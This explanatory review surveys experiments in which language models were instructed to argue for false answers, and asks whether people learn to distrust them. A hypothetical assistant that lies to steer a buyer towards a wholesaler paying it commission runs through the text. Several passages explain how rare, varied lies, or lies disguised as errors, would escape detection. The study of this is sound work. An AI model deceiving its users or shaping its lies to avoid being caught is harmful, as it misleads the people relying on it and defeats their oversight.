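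Participants' final ratings are consistent with this. They thought human and AI advisors with good records had said incorrect things about equally often, but only the AI came to be seen as reliable, with a reliability rating of 5.4 out of 7 for a perfect record and 4.3 for a mixed one. Another possible reason is that people expect software to behave consistently. Nearly all participants (94%) could tell when their advisor was an AI, so they may have treated its past behaviour as a better guide to its future behaviour than they would a stranger's.

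### Resisting a lie without distrusting the liar

Even without feedback, people had some ability to detect the lies. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right advisor persuaded 83% of participants who disagreed with it, while the always-wrong advisor persuaded only 53%. In Experiment 3, the figures for true and false answers were 81% and 48%. By the fifth conversation, however, the always-wrong advisor was just as persuasive as the always-right one, which suggests that resisting its earlier lies had not led people to distrust it.

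Participants seem to have judged each argument separately. In Experiment 2, the true answers had the advantage in the first conversation (88% against 54%), before the advisor had a track record. In Experiment 3, the advantage was not detectable in the first conversation and grew over the next three, which could mean that distrust was building. If so, the distrust had no visible effect on the last conversation.

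Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. People need only a belief about physics or probability to reject one argument, but to trust the advisor less because of it, they have to assume that they were right and the advisor was wrong, which nobody confirms without feedback. The buyer might reject a recommendation because she remembers free delivery, decide that she or the assistant may have misread something, and read the next recommendation with an open mind.

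How well people resisted false arguments also depended on how confident they were in their own answers. Jones and colleagues combined data from all four experiments, using only conversations where the advisor's record could not distort the comparison. They estimated that people who were 50% confident accepted true and false arguments from the AI about equally often, while people who were 90% confident accepted true arguments about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. Almost all of this difference arose because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead.

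This protection is limited, because participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. (The researchers had chosen questions that people get wrong, so confidence may be a better guide elsewhere.) People also tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, and the experiments found little or no resistance in those cases. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire.

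People's resistance to false advice seems to come from hearing the advisor's argument. Among people without feedback in Experiment 3, hints given without an argument were about as persuasive when false (32%) as when true (25%). An advisor that has to explain a false answer may contradict itself or say something the listener knows is untrue.

When the AI was lying, it used less mathematics, appealed less often to general principles such as scientific laws, and more often began by sympathising with the participant's point of view. AI advisors also conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. A person who knew about this pattern could have used it to spot a lying advisor. GPT-5, however, did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that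 produced the most concessions. The newer model also seems to have followed its instructions more strictly. Concessions are a clue only when the advisor fails at its task, so they may disappear as advisors improve.

### Suspicion that did not reach behaviour

Participants' ratings suggest that some of them had noticed more than their decisions showed. After Experiment 2, participants rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the always-right advisor an average of 3.0 and the always-wrong advisor 4.0, although they had followed both equally often in the last conversation. In Experiment 1, participants who received feedback gave the always-wrong advisor only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them then switched to its answer.

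People answered the questionnaires at the end, so they may have revised their opinion of the advisor only when asked for it. If so, asking the buyer to rate the assistant every Friday might make her think about her suspicions as well as measure them, though nobody has tested whether this would change what she orders.

Even people who knew that the advisor had been wrong could not tell whether it had made mistakes or had been told to mislead them. The questionnaire asked how likely it was that the advisor had made errors, and how likely that somebody had told it to argue for a wrong answer. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong advisor scored 5.7 on the first question and 5.9 on the second, and the half-right advisor scored 4.9 on both. In fact, every false answer came from an instruction to mislead, and the model could have answered the questions correctly without one.

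An advisor that passes off its lies as errors can lead the buyer to double-check unusual orders instead of every recommendation to buy from the wholesaler that pays the commission.

### How people learned without feedback in other experiments

Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would learn something without feedback, partly because of two earlier studies of human and simulated advisors. The advisors in those studies made errors but were not instructed to deceive.

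In the older of the two, *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people when historical events had happened and gave them advice in the form of a year and a range. People can sometimes recognize a bad advisor in this task without seeing the correct answers. If the advisor dates the US constitution to 1450, or offers a range from 1100 to 2020, anyone with a rough idea of American history can tell that it knows very little. A guess close to the truth, such as 1778, may bring back a half-forgotten memory that confirms it.

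Questions with two options reveal much less about an advisor's honesty, because a false answer looks the same whether the advisor is slightly misinformed, completely ignorant or lying. The buyer is choosing between two wholesalers, but if the assistant also had to state the price each would charge, she might notice a figure that made no sense. However, the AI could explain away an implausible answer, which an advisor who can give only a number cannot do.

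*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposed that people can treat their own opinion as a substitute for feedback. They should trust the advisor less if it disagrees with an answer they are sure of. If they are unsure, they should adjust their trust less, because disagreement is then weaker evidence about the advisor.

A formula shows when counting agreements can work. With two possible answers, if the person is right with probability *a*, the advisor is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent, then

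chance that they agree = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time in 54%. Agreement is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. If the person is right only half the time, the chance of agreement is 50% whatever the advisor's accuracy, so counting agreements gives no information about that accuracy.

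The 46 participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment had a good opportunity to use this information. In each of 500 rounds, they judged which of two boxes shown briefly on a screen contained more dots, then heard from one of four simulated advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time on their own. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

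Participants overall rated the more accurate advisors as more competent (p = 0.003), and feedback had no detectable effect on this difference. Among the 23 people who received no feedback, the effect of accuracy on ratings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). They probably learned something, but it is less certain that they learned as much as the people who received feedback.

Jones and colleagues' design removed this source of information. Participants had initially been wrong about exactly half of the questions in the first four conversations, and every advisor agreed with them exactly half the time. They had also been very confident about all four, so they could not use differences in confidence to decide which disagreements counted as evidence against the advisor. The design may therefore partly explain why they did not learn without feedback. People might do better in ordinary life,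 where their confident beliefs are more often right than wrong.

The advantage for a mostly honest advisor would still be small. If the buyer is right on 70% of mornings by herself and her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's lies, she would agree with a perfectly honest assistant on 70 mornings in a hundred, and with one that lies 10% of the time on 66. She would need more than 500 mornings for that difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. She could learn faster by counting only the mornings when she has good reason to be certain, but she would have few of them.

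Agreement can also mislead people. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people will overestimate an advisor that shares their mistakes, because it will agree with them even when both are wrong. Jones's always-wrong advisor similarly supported two mistakes that participants had made with great confidence, and only feedback could show them that this support was worthless. The buyer's assistant could exploit this by lying only when she already prefers the more expensive wholesaler.

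### Answers that people could check for themselves

The buyer cannot see the other wholesaler's invoice, but people often use AI for problems they could solve alone with some effort. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this situation using seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

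In the first of three studies, 238 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, while 121 worked without one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The wrong answers, about half of the total, therefore count as deceptive advice.

Participants received no feedback on their answers and consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% versus 65%), and their confidence did not fall detectably as the number of faulty answers increased.

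The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because participants gave no answer before consulting it and some would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without a chatbot avoids this problem. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71% when its answer was correct and 31% when it was faulty, including puzzles for which they did not consult it. Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, a substantial drop given that people could have ignored the chatbot and worked out the answer themselves.

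In the third study, which had 450 participants, Shaw and Nave tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group received neither incentives nor feedback.

| Share of advice followed, when consulted | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
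|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Faulty advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |

People followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, rather than losing confidence in all of it, as often happens after a visible error. They still accepted more than half of the false answers.

Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so their study cannot separate the two effects. The feedback could not have taught people which answers were false, because the chatbot was right or wrong at random on each puzzle. At most, it could warn them to check the chatbot. The money gave them a reason to check, and they clearly tried harder. When no chatbot was available, the group with incentives and feedback was right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the other group.

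That kind of effort helps when the person can test the advice by reasoning. Someone who suspects that the ball does not cost 10 cents can add up the prices and see that the total would be $1.20. The buyer cannot check the assistant's recommendation this way, because she has to ask the other wholesaler what it charges.

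## Do misleading explanations lose their force when people meet many of them?

The produce buyer might learn to resist the assistant's lies without checking any prices. After reading enough false reasons, such as invented delivery charges, she might start to recognise suspicious ones. Or she might find all of the assistant's reasons less convincing, including the honest ones, in which case she would rely on it less without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

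In two experiments, people read many deceptive AI explanations in one sitting. About half of the explanations were deceptive in one experiment, and three quarters in the other. Participants received no outcome feedback during either session.

### Twenty headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating a headline, participants saw an AI's verdict on it and could change their rating. About half of them saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. To get deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 explain why false headlines were true and why true ones were false.

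An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports larger totals of 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it also includes participants who judged trivia statements instead of headlines.

The coefficients in their regression imply these average final ratings for headlines:

| Headlines and AI response | Honest AI | Deceptive AI | Effect of deception |
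|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines, verdict only | 1.68 | 2.39 | +0.71 |
| False headlines, verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 2.64 | +1.03 |
| True headlines, verdict only | 3.62 | 2.61 | −1.01 |
| True headlines, verdict and explanation | 3.77 | 2.36 | −1.41 |

A bare verdict did most of the damage. Adding an explanation increased the effect of deception by 0.32 points for false headlines (p = 0.009) and by 0.40 points for true ones. People who read deceptive explanations ended up believing the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. (Danry and colleagues report coefficients of −1.72 and −0.72 for true headlines, but these measure the difference from the effect on false headlines, so they have to be added to 0.71 and 0.32.)

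Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They were not necessarily better arguments, because honest explanations had less room to move people's ratings if those already leaned towards the truth. For trivia, deceptive verdicts had a large effect, but adding explanations did not detectably increase it.

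Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if it would not establish the verdict even when true. For example, GPT-3 supported the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize by citing an honour for his research on HIV. Invalid deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones (p = 0.02), but validity made no detectable difference for true headlines. The result for false headlines rests on few examples, as the published list contains only 11 false headlines, four with a valid deceptive explanation and seven with an invalid one. One of those seven headlines claimed that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, so some of the invalid explanations may have failed because the headline was absurd.

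Self-rated knowledge gave people little protection against deceptive explanations. When the AI gave these explanations, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it only 0.05 points less, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 points less in the other three conditions. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who think they are knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations, but these figures fit a milder interpretation, that such people lost most of a small advantage. Because participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's response, a confident explanation may have made some of them feel better informed.

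People who trusted the AI more were more affected by its deceptive verdicts. For false headlines, the effect was about a third of a point larger for each standard deviation of trust. Explanations did not detectably change this relationship. Participants rated their trust after the 20 headlines, so those who found the AI convincing may have come to trust it as a result.

These are averages over the whole session, so they cannot show whether the twentieth explanation had less force than the first. The statistical models included whether the headline was true, whether the AI was deceptive and whether it gave an explanation, but not when the headline appeared. Participants learned only at the end that some of the AI's responses had been deceptive. The researchers showed the headlines in random order and published their data, so someone could compare early and late ratings if the files record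 the order.

GPT-3 is also several generations old, and its explanations often failed to support its verdicts. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, so people would have fewer flaws to notice and learn from.

### Forty questions, thirty of them answered wrongly

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) examined how trust changed over a session. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, business, history and mathematics. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation, which the researchers had generated with Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, in random order.

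The researchers told the model which answer to defend and which techniques to use, such as citations, analogies or flattery. In one sample question, the AI says that the epiglottis keeps food out of the larynx by moving upward, when it actually folds down. In its explanation, the AI compares the epiglottis to a smart lid and cites a physiology textbook, including the ISBN.

Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating. They did not answer the questions themselves, so the study measured trust but not reliance.

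| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 14% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

When people judged answers by the explanation, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, and the 0.06-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.25). When they judged by their own knowledge, they trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones.

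Participants chose a reason for each question, so the same person could judge by the explanation on one and by their own knowledge on the next. These rows therefore do not compare two kinds of people. Participants also chose the reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a mistake would probably credit their own knowledge, so the first row would be left with many of the questions that participants could not check. The near-tie therefore suggests that people without relevant knowledge could not distinguish a good explanation from a persuasive false one. It does not show that explanations made their judgement worse, since Fan and colleagues had no group that saw answers without explanations.

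Across all the ratings, people trusted right answers by about 0.4 points more than wrong ones. Most of this gap came from questions they were likely to know something about. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers 0.2 points more than right ones (p = 0.009). In politics and history, people trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones, but they trusted them 0.34 points more in biology and medicine and 0.51 points more in business.

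Participants could not have learned to spot the lies by their style, because right and wrong answers had the same kinds of explanation. The techniques that worked best for wrong answers were ones an expert might use, such as citing sources and statistics in a neutral tone. The exact ranking is less certain, because there were up to 126 combinations of techniques, with an average of about 45 ratings of wrong answers for each.

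That left participants with two ways to protect themselves. They could check what each explanation claimed, or they could notice that the AI was often wrong and trust it less in general.

### A small decline in trust

Trust fell by 0.005 points per question (p = 0.007), or about 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 7 over the 39 steps from the first question to the last. Participants' typical levels of trust varied far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Fan and colleagues also describe average trust falling from 4.9 to 4.5, twice the drop that their straight-line estimate implies. Trust may have fallen faster over the first few questions, or the first average may have been high by chance.

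Either figure is small given that the AI was right only a quarter of the time. Under the Bayesian rule described earlier, a person who began 90% sure of the AI, and gave that belief the weight of ten observations, would be only 38% sure after seeing 10 successes and 30 failures. Participants saw the explanations but not the results, and their trust hardly changed. Jones and colleagues' participants were similarly slow to react without feedback.

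Even this decline might reflect tiredness or boredom rather than a response to deception, since sessions took 45 minutes on average. A comparison group that saw 40 right answers would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

If the decline was a response to the wrong answers, participants could have become either better at telling right answers from wrong ones or more doubtful of the AI in general. If trust in every answer fell by 0.2 points, the change would be general doubt, because the gap in trust between right and wrong answers would stay the same. If trust in right answers held steady while trust in wrong ones fell by 0.27 points, participants would have become better at telling the two apart, but average trust would still fall by about 0.2 because three quarters of the answers were wrong. Fan and colleagues estimated one slope for all the answers together,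 which fits both cases. Separate slopes for right and wrong answers would distinguish them.

General doubt would have been a sensible response to this AI, since most of its answers were wrong, but a poor response to the buyer's assistant, which would tell her about four lies in 40 mornings. If 30 wrong answers lower trust by only 0.2 points, four would presumably lower it less, unless rare lies stand out more among honest advice. This experiment cannot test whether they do, because every participant saw the same proportion of wrong answers.

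Whether the previous answer had been right also made little difference, changing people's trust in the current one by only 0.01 points. By comparison, they trusted a right answer 0.37 points more than a wrong one. A lie could affect the next rating only if the participant noticed it, so the few who did may have reacted more strongly than this average suggests.

Participants' general trust in AI did not clearly rise or fall either. Most gave the same rating before and after the session. Fan and colleagues report that 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" and 10.9% moved the other way. They call the second group smaller, although it is slightly larger by their own figures.

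### Runs of suspicion

Fan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that repeatedly detecting misleading explanations gradually erodes trust, while runs of honest ones restore it. People trusted the next answer less after longer streaks of detected misleading explanations (a correlation of −0.276). Their average trust was 4.1 after one detection and close to 2 after ten in a row. Trust was higher after longer honest streaks (a correlation of 0.320), rising from 4.2 after one honest explanation to more than 5.8 after ten.

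This apparent learning from experience depends on what counts as detection. Participants never said whether they thought an answer was wrong. Fan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as "detected" if the participant's trust rating for it was 1 to 3, and as "not detected" if it was 5 to 7. A streak of ten detections is therefore ten low ratings in a row, and the finding is that people who have just given many low ratings tend to give another.

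The honest streaks probably have a similar problem. Each participant saw only ten right answers, scattered at random among 40 questions. The chance of all ten coming in a row is about one in 27 million, so a streak of ten must be something other than ten right answers in a row. It could be a run of answers that the participant rated highly, which would include wrong answers they had accepted.

Stable differences between people could produce both correlations even if nobody's trust changed. For example, if half of the participants are sceptics who give low ratings to 70% of answers, and the other half give them to 20%, regardless of what happened before, then 45% of all ratings are low. After one low rating, the chance that the same person's next rating is low is 59%, because that person is more likely to be a sceptic. After three in a row it is 69%, because almost everyone with such a run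 is a sceptic. Longer streaks would therefore predict lower trust without any learning.

The published figures suggest that differences between people were large enough to matter. They account for roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings (a variance of 0.888 out of about 3.4), so any two ratings by the same person would have a correlation of about 0.26, however far apart they came in the session. Both streak correlations are close to this. The comparison is rough, because a streak summarises several ratings, but it leaves little of either correlation that only a change of mind could explain.

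A better test would compare each participant's rating after a streak with that person's own average. It would also need a measure of detection other than trust, such as asking people whether they think the answer is wrong. Without these changes, the streaks are very weak evidence about whether the buyer would grow more suspicious after seeing through several false claims about delivery charges.

### People with more experience of AI

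People may learn to handle AI explanations over months of use, even if 45 minutes is too short. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared 283 people with and without previous experience of AI. The AI in the study made errors but was not designed to mislead, so the study is only indirect evidence about deception.

Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, once before and once after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only its suggestions, while others also saw which facts about the student had counted most, as highlights in a table, a bar chart or a written text. Participants received no feedback on their choices.

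| When the AI disagreed with the first choice | With AI experience | Without AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong suggestion | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| Switched to a correct suggestion | 47.1% | 51.0% |
| Difference | 14.8 points | 10.8 points |

Experienced people were misled less often, but they also took correct advice less often. About half of their improvement in resisting wrong suggestions therefore came from general scepticism, and the other half came from a better ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

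The two effects roughly cancelled out, so experience changed which mistakes people made more than how many. The overall switch rates imply that the AI was right in about 64% of disagreements. If that was true for both groups, experienced people ended up with the right answer in about 54.5% of disagreements and inexperienced people in about 54.2%.

Written explanations produced a larger difference. People without AI experience switched to the AI's suggestion 73.3% of the time when it was wrong and 76.7% when it was right, so they were easy to persuade and barely told right suggestions from wrong ones. For experienced people, the figures were 36.9% and 51.1%. This is the study's best sign that experience helps people judge an explanation, but only 74 participants saw written explanations, and the AI made only four errors per participant. Spillner and colleagues did not test whether the two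 groups differed in how well they told right suggestions from wrong ones, and they leave open whether experienced users are better judges or just more sceptical.

They also did not assign people to gain experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as education or confidence. Fan and colleagues found no sign that familiarity with AI helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who were slightly familiar with AI trusted right answers 0.66 points more than wrong ones, compared with 0.35 points for people who were very familiar with it. The slightly familiar group had only about 16 people, so the difference may not be real, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people learned to see through misleading explanations by using AI.

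Repeated exposure to misleading explanations may not help people much, partly because they often do not read them. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations, telling participants to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, and participants generally spent about half as long on a suggestion when it matched their own view. The buyer would therefore learn little from a false claim about delivery charges if she already favoured the wholesaler it supported, because she would barely look at it.

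## Does rare deception keep reliance high?

If reading false explanations teaches the produce buyer little, she must learn about the assistant's honesty mostly from the lies she discovers. She discovers lies at the rate *p* × *d*, where *p* is the deception rate and *d* is the probability that she discovers a given lie. This rate can be very low even when neither *p* nor *d* is.

Suppose the assistant lies on 2% of mornings instead of 10%, and she finds out about one lie in four. Over 200 mornings, it tells her four lies and she discovers one of them on average. The chance that she discovers none is

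(1 − 0.02 × 0.25)²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

More than a third of buyers in her position would therefore discover no lies. The buyer also could not work out the deception rate from her discoveries alone. If the assistant lied on 10% of mornings and she found out about only one lie in 20, she would still discover lies on 0.5% of mornings, although it would be lying five times as often.

Jones and colleagues point out that earlier studies of persuasion by language models had not systematically varied the AI's accuracy, and their own experiments did not test a low deception rate. The argument that rare deception keeps reliance high is therefore based on arithmetic, on research into gambles, visual search, automation and human liars, and on AI studies in which the advice was nearly always bad.

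### What a careful learner would conclude

Imagine a buyer who learns by Bayes' rule and starts with a uniform prior, which means that she treats every deception rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* recommendations and *k* discovered lies, her estimate of the deception rate is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the earlier rule for beliefs about an AI's accuracy, with a starting belief of 50% that counts as much as two observations. One discovered lie in 200 recommendations gives an estimate of 2/202, or about 1%. That is half the true rate because, although her arithmetic is correct, she counted three undiscovered lies as honest advice.

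This matters when lies are expensive. Let each honest recommendation that she follows gain her 1 unit, and let each lie cost her *L* units. Following the assistant pays on average as long as

*L* < (1 − *p*) / *p*

At the true lying rate of 2%, following the assistant benefits her only if she loses less than 49 units per lie. She estimates the rate at 1%, which raises that limit to 100, so she keeps following the assistant even if she loses 70 units per lie. In that case, she expects to gain about 0.3 units a morning but loses 0.42 on average. Over 200 mornings, she gains 196 units from honest advice and loses 280 from the four lies.

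| Lies discovered in 200 mornings | Chance | Her estimate of the deception rate | She follows while a lie costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.5% | 201 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.5% | 66 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 2.0% or more | 50 or less |

When each lie causes a loss of 70, about 74% of such learners are still following the assistant at the end, because they have discovered at most one lie. A learner who had discovered all four would have estimated the deception rate at 2.5% and stopped following the assistant at any loss above 39. Over this many mornings, a low deception rate misleads learners only when some lies go undiscovered.

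A user could correct her estimate of how many times the AI lied if she knew the probability of discovering each lie. At 25%, for example, one discovery suggests about four lies. But to work out that probability, she would need to know how many lies she had missed.

The example also assumes that she can lose 70 units without noticing. That is plausible if the loss is the gap between the price she paid and a price she never saw, but much less so if the vegetables fail to arrive. A larger loss probably makes discovery more likely, which limits how much she can lose to a lie without detecting it.

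With a uniform prior, the buyer starts out expecting half of all recommendations to be lies. Jones's participants started out much more trusting. Suppose the buyer instead began by expecting 99% of recommendations to be honest, and gave that belief the weight of 100 mornings' experience. She would then estimate a deception rate of 0.7% from the same record, and would keep following the assistant until a lie cost her 149.

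### Rare losses learned from experience

People may react too little to rare events even when they see every outcome. The best-known evidence comes from choices between gambles, with no advisor or deception involved. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and learned what each one paid by pressing it, as often as they liked, before choosing which to play for money.

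One of the six problems resembles the buyer's. Students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's average loss was slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Only 36% of the students who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Every difference was in the direction expected if people give too little weight to rare events they learn about from experience, and five of the six were statistically significant.

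One reason was that students stopped early, typically after drawing only 15 outcomes per problem, divided between the two buttons, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that people respond to a rare loss once they have seen it.

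The buyer's 200 mornings give her less evidence about deception than 15 draws of an event with a 10% chance would. She discovers a lie on only 0.5% of mornings, so she can expect one discovery in 200 mornings, the same number as in ten draws. The probability of seeing none is also similar (37% for the buyer and 35% for ten draws).

Recent draws also seemed to count for more. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into two halves, the second half predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%. Rare events usually haven't happened recently, so such a bias would make people underweight them however long they observed. If the buyer discovers one lie at a random point in 200 mornings, the discovery will be about 100 mornings old, on average, by the end.

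Psychologists disagree about how much of this is a bias. Fox and Hadar attributed the result to sampling error: people react sensibly to what they have seen, but they have seen too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error explains. The buyer will give a lie its full weight once she discovers it if Fox and Hadar are right, but will underreact to it if Barron and Ursino are. Either way, she would underestimate the deception rate, because she never discovers three of the four lies.

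An earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, described by Hertwig and colleagues, is closer to the buyer's situation because every choice counted. People chose repeatedly between two buttons and saw the outcome each time. One button always gave 3 points, and the other gave 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. Of these people, 63% chose the riskier button, compared with 20% of people in an older study who had read a description of the same gamble. Experience seems to have made people more willing to accept an occasional failure.

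### Lies that are rare are easier to miss

Research on visual search suggests that the discovery probability falls when the deception rate does, at least for lies that people could catch by paying attention. The discussion so far has treated the two separately.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target object in cluttered pictures. A later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reports that they missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At those rates, people searching 1,000 pictures would find 465 of 500 targets in the first case and 7 of 10 in the second, so a 50-fold drop in targets would lead to a 66-fold drop in finds.

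The result has held up well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that there was no target, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. They wanted more evidence before reporting a target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not detectably change (p = 0.27). Most of the studies used rates of 2–5% for rare targets, close to the buyer's 2%. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

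If half of the assistant's claims were false, an odd delivery charge might prompt the buyer to call and check. After a hundred mornings without trouble, she may find the same charge just as odd but accept it without calling.

Feedback made the shift larger, by about one standard deviation when people learned the answer after every picture. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of answering "no". Similarly, feedback on honest advice made the first lie more persuasive to Jones's participants. The buyer gets very little feedback, so this effect may be weaker for her. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start to count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare, but in visual search, withholding feedback usually just weakens the shift.

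People miss extremely rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from millions of searches, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them 27% of the times they appeared. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the rate was 92%. An assistant that lied 2% of the time could be harder to catch if it varied its lies, because each kind could then appear less than 1% of the time. Four lies in 200 mornings might concern a delivery charge, a minimum order, a late harvest and a discount, and the buyer would see each kind only once.

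People may miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Higher stakes can help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity affected their searches more than reward did. The buyer may therefore read the assistant's reasons more carefully before a big order, but months of uneventful mornings will still make the buyer less careful.

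The comparison with visual search is limited. Anyone who looks hard enough at the screen can see a knife in a suitcase, but careful reading will not expose a price the assistant has invented if the buyer has no way of seeing the price herself. Her chance of discovering the deception was low to begin with.

### Complacency and the presumption of honesty

Engineers and psychologists call it "complacency" when people fail to monitor a machine that has been working steadily. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. After about 20 minutes, participants caught far fewer of these misses if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task,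 they caught the misses well in both conditions.

The machine in the experiment made errors without any aim to mislead, but both conditions apply to the buyer. An assistant that is honest on 98% of mornings is consistently reliable, and she consults it while managing a kitchen's supplies. The experiment also suggests that erratic advice would keep her more alert than reliable advice does. An advisor whose lies came in bursts would be easier to catch than one that spread the same number of lies evenly over time.

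Evidence about human liars supports the same conclusion. The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in his truth-default theory that people normally assume what they hear is honest, without considering whether it is. They stop assuming this when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a warning from someone else, or a statement that contradicts what they know. Levine considers the assumption sensible, because most people tell few lies and communication would be slow if everyone checked everything. But it leaves people vulnerable to the occasional lie, and in experiments they do little better than chance at detecting lies by listening.

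On this theory, the buyer keeps trusting the assistant because nothing has triggered her suspicion. If the assistant told her that one of the wholesalers paid its maker a commission, she would read each recommendation of that wholesaler differently. Complacency grows as a machine keeps working, whereas Levine's truth default is there from the first conversation. Jones's participants relied heavily on their advisors from the start, which fits the truth default better.

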